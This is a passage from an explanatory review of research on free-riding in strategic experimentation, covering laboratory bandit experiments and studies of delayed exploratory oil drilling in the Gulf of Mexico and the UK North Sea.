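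With these payoffs, a lone learner should explore until her belief that the arm is good falls to 23 percent, which happens after two minutes without a success. Linked groups reach that belief sooner because they pool their failures, so their members would spend less time exploring even if nobody free-rode. Hoelzemann and Klein therefore also compared players at similar beliefs, between 23 and 34 percent for pairs and between 23 and 36 percent for groups of three. In these ranges a lone learner should still explore, but in every Markov perfect equilibrium at least one member of a linked group does not.

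| | Pairs, linked | Pairs, independent | Threes, linked | Threes, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent exploring, all beliefs | 59% | 82% | 54% | 84% |
| Time spent exploring where theory predicts free-riding | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Players who stopped once and for good | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Time with exactly one member exploring | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Switches between arms per game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

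Players with independent arms should have explored all the time in the range where theory predicts free-riding, but they did so only 78 percent of the time. Free-riding can't explain that 22-point shortfall. Linking the arms lowered exploration by another 27 points. Eye-tracking confirmed that players knew where to look for information. In linked pairs, 61 percent of players' glances went to their own results, compared with 87 percent in pairs with independent arms. Linked groups earned more than independent ones, by about 20 percent in pairs and 45 percent in groups of three.

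However, members of linked groups also held back from exploring at more optimistic beliefs, where theory says that everyone should explore. At those beliefs, pairs explored 68 percent of the time if their arms were linked and 90 percent if they weren't. Groups of three explored 63 percent of the time if linked and 93 percent if not. In pairs, linking had a somewhat larger effect where theory predicts free-riding, and the difference was statistically significant. In groups of three, the difference wasn't significant. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that players meant to free-ride at the beliefs where theory predicts it but judged their beliefs imprecisely.

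Risk aversion might also account for some of the difference that the comparison attributes to free-riding. A risk-averse player may prefer to wait at beliefs where the risk-neutral player assumed in the theory would explore. She can let somebody else take the risk if her arm is linked to theirs, but she has to explore to learn anything if it is independent. Hoelzemann and Klein asked players about their attitudes to risk and could not establish an effect on behaviour, though with 100 players they might have missed a modest one.

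Two of the six games lasted long enough for beliefs to fall below 23 percent in both halves. Players with independent arms should have stopped exploring by then, but they still explored 65 to 76 percent of the time. They had explored too little when they should have been optimistic and now explored too much, which is consistent with responding too weakly to evidence. Players with linked arms explored less, 33 to 51 percent of the time, so there was no sign that they explored to encourage one another. Theory predicts no encouragement effect in this game but does predict one in games with inconclusive breakthroughs, which Hoelzemann and Klein leave for later work to test.

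### Turn-taking

Most players with independent arms used a single cut-off, as a lone learner should, but fewer than a third of those with linked arms did. Even that share overstates the use of cut-offs, because 30 of the 35 cases in linked pairs came from two games, one that lasted only 32 seconds and one that had a breakthrough almost at once.

Players with linked arms seem to have taken turns instead. If two people chose at random and were equally likely to explore, exactly one of them would be exploring at most half of the time. In linked pairs, exactly one person explored 63 percent of the time. For three people the limit is 44 percent, and linked groups of three reached 50 percent. Members of linked pairs also switched arms nearly four times as often as members of other pairs, which suggests that one person wasn't doing most of the exploring.

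Hoelzemann and Klein had thought that players might settle on the simpler equilibrium of Hörner and colleagues, in which everybody explores down to the lone learner's cut-off. But Hoelzemann and Klein calculated that each player would earn only 8 to 20 units more per game from it than from taking turns, or 8 to 20 Australian cents if that game was the one paid out. Players had almost no financial reason to prefer either equilibrium, so they might behave differently when more depends on the choice.

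### Other reasons to explore too little

Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009), in *Be My Guinea Pig*, separated free-riding from other motives by changing the partner. In the experiment, 52 students played 20 rounds in pairs. In each round, they chose twice between a fixed sum and three draws from an urn. The urn held red and blue balls in unknown proportions, and each red ball paid \$5. Both players saw the results of any draws before they chose again. If every proportion is equally likely, three draws are worth \$7.50 on average.

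The most interesting player could get \$8 for the safe choice, and she knew whether her partner could get \$4 or \$12 for it. A partner with \$12 has no reason to explore, so she can get information only by exploring herself. Exploring costs her \$0.50 on average in the first period, but she can use the results in the second. By Bayes' rule, she expects \$16.75 over both periods if she explores first and \$16 if she doesn't. A partner with \$4 will explore anyway, so she expects \$17.25 if she watches first and \$16.89 if she explores too.

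These students explored 47 percent of the time with a \$12 partner and 22 percent of the time with a \$4 partner. Their own payoffs and the urn were the same in both cases, so the difference shows that they considered what their partners would do. They also considered the future, because someone who ignored it would never explore.

They also made mistakes more often when mistakes cost more. With a \$12 partner, 53 percent gave up an expected \$0.75 by not exploring, while with a \$4 partner only 22 percent gave up \$0.36 by exploring. If they had just been careless, they should have made the cheaper mistake more often, so they seem to have leaned towards the safe option. In the later journal article, *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2016) attribute the lack of exploration to error and somewhat pessimistic initial beliefs, not to attitudes to risk. For example,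 if a student expected 40 percent of the balls to be red, three draws would be worth \$6 to her and exploring would cost her \$2, not \$0.50.

Experiments with lone learners remove free-riding. In the first chapter of Hudja's dissertation, *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, people played the exponential bandit by themselves. They responded to their initial odds, the safe payoff and the discount rate as theory predicts, but they commonly gave up too early. Hudja found support for several explanations, including risk aversion, updating beliefs too little, and distorted judgments of probability. Hoelzemann and Klein also describe experiments by C. M. Anderson in which people explored too little but were willing to pay more than theory predicts for perfect information, so they can't have undervalued information. Anderson attributes the under-exploration to ambiguity aversion,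 a dislike of options whose odds are unknown.

These studies disagree about risk aversion, which affects how a company should encourage exploration. If people are too pessimistic, the company could give them better information, but if they dislike risk, it might have to insure them against bad results. None of these experiments used bonuses or advice to get people to explore, so they provide little evidence about how well either would work.

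Players in all these games shared only information. *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025) is a laboratory experiment on teams that also share the prize, like those of Bonatti and Hörner.

### Waiting for a neighbour to drill

An oil company that drills an exploration well is pulling a risky arm, and neighbouring firms can learn from the result. Hendricks and Porter, in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (1996), studied 2,255 leases in the Gulf of Mexico that the US government sold between 1954 and 1979. A firm had five years to start exploring or it lost the lease. A well cost about \$1.5 million in 1972 dollars, and only half of the explored leases produced oil or gas in commercial quantities.

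Suppose two firms own neighbouring leases. Let $V$ be what a firm expects to earn by drilling now, $W$ what it expects if it can decide after seeing its neighbour's result, and $\beta$ the value today of a dollar earned next quarter. If the neighbour drills in any given quarter with probability $q$, the firm is indifferent between drilling and waiting when

$$q=\frac{(1-\beta)V}{\beta(W-V)}.$$

Hendricks and Porter put the value of drilling now, $V$, at \$3.65 million and the quarterly discount factor, $\beta$, at 0.99, so waiting a quarter costs about \$37,000. If the neighbour drills first, a dry well could save the firm the cost of its own, which makes the gain from having waited, $W-V$, about \$0.75 million. A 5 percent chance that the neighbour drills is therefore enough to justify waiting. If both firms drill with this probability each quarter, there is a 15 percent chance that neither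 drills before the last quarter of the lease. A single owner of both leases would drill one at once and then decide about the other.

The actual pattern was similar. Where the government had sold more than 20 leases in the same area and year, firms began exploring 32 percent of them in the first year. They began exploring 23, 15 and 17 percent of those that remained in the next three years, and 30 percent in the final year. Over the whole sample, the quarterly rate peaked just before the leases expired. Firms never explored 24 percent of the leases, although they had paid millions of dollars for many of them.

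An owner with no neighbours might also wait until just before the deadline to drill, for example in the hope of a higher oil price, so a rush at the end doesn't prove that firms were waiting for one another. Hendricks and Porter note that real prices hardly changed for most of the period, which makes the price explanation less likely. They also found that a firm's original bid was a good predictor of its drilling at first but not by the end of the lease, as one would expect if firms had learned something in the meantime.

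Other evidence is weaker. When a few firms hold most of the leases in an area, they keep more of the benefit of their own wells, so they should wait less. Hendricks and Porter found such a difference in the first year, but it wasn't statistically significant. Firms also responded less than expected to their neighbours' successes. In areas with only a few leases, drilling often ended well before the deadline, which may mean that a few neighbours can coordinate. But with only three leases, there is also less chance that any will be drilled late.

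### The cost of free-riding in the North Sea

*Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) estimates how much firms lost by waiting. The data cover British waters in the northern North Sea from 1964 to 1990. The government licensed the area in blocks of about 22 by 18 kilometres, and a firm could usually keep the results of a well confidential for five years. Success on one block made success on a neighbouring block considerably more likely, so firms could learn a lot from one another's wells.

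A firm's drilling responded to other firms' results 20 to 50 percent as strongly as to its own. From this difference, Hodgson estimates that firms behaved as if they had a 64 percent chance of learning a rival's result before its official release. Firms were also more likely to drill when they held more of the surrounding blocks, perhaps because they collect licences where they expect to find oil. But a firm explored less after licensing rounds in which other firms got more of the nearby blocks, even allowing for its own licences, which fits free-riding better.

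To estimate the cost of the waiting, Hodgson simulated the industry under different assumptions. Surplus is oil revenue minus exploration and production costs, in billions of 2015 dollars. The discounted figures are its value in 1964.

| Simulation | Exploration wells | Blocks developed | Surplus | Surplus, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated behaviour | 1,554 | 34 | 42.4 | 5.4 |
| No reason to wait for others | 1,675 | 56 | 64.5 | 9.3 |
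| All results visible, behaviour unchanged | 1,574 | 39 | 52.3 | 7.0 |
| All results visible, firms adjust | 1,557 | 37 | 39.8 | 4.7 |
| All results visible, firms maximize joint profit | 2,202 | 89 | 81.6 | 13.0 |

Hodgson removes the reason to wait by assuming that each firm believes no other firm will ever drill again and no hidden result will ever come out. Firms then explore about a year and a half earlier, and total surplus rises by 52 percent. This increase measures the surplus lost because firms have an incentive to wait. No policy could achieve it, because the firms' beliefs are false and they still learn from wells they didn't expect.

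It may also overstate that cost. The simulations stop in 1990, so a block that a firm would have developed in 1991 counts as lost rather than delayed. The model also predicts fewer developed blocks than there really were. Besides, the firms might have been waiting for a better oil price, since prices swung widely in these years. Hodgson simulates firms that expect constant prices and concludes that price uncertainty mattered much less than free-riding. But the published table gives the same figures for this simulation as for an unrelated one about the layout of licences, so one of the two columns is probably a mistake.

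### Releasing results sooner or later

If firms saw every result at once but drilled as before, they would waste fewer wells on poor areas, and total surplus would rise by 23 percent. But better information about rivals' wells also gives firms more reason to wait. When Hodgson lets them adjust their drilling, the whole gain disappears, and surplus ends up slightly below its original level.

Hodgson then varies the confidentiality period. In his simulation, immediate release gives a discounted surplus of \$6.85 billion, 28 percent more than the actual five-year rule. Surplus is also higher than under the actual rule when the period is seven and a half years. A longer period gives firms less reason to delay drilling, while a shorter one helps them choose better places to drill. Cutting the period from five years to zero would reduce the number of wells by about 2.5 percent if the flow of information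 stayed the same, and would raise the number of developed blocks per well by 11.6 percent if drilling behaviour stayed the same.

The two results are hard to reconcile. In both simulations, firms see every result immediately and adjust to it, yet discounted surplus falls from the original \$5.4 billion to \$4.7 billion in one and rises to \$6.85 billion in the other. Until somebody explains the difference, the 28 percent gain is weak evidence for immediate release. It is better established that sharing results has a benefit and a drawback of similar size, so a regulator can't assume that more openness leads to more discovery.

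A government could also give each firm blocks that lie close together, so that it learns more from its own wells and less from its rivals'. Hodgson finds that this would raise discounted surplus by 4 percent without changing how many blocks each firm holds, but that gain is smaller than the simulation's margin of error.

Firms could solve the problem themselves by selling their results or planning wells together. Some do form partnerships, and firms in the Gulf of Mexico agreed to split the revenue from shared oil pools on 383 of the 2,255 leases. Hodgson thinks, as do Hendricks and Porter, that competition for future licences discourages firms from cooperating more. A firm that shares what it has learned about one block may help a rival win the next one.
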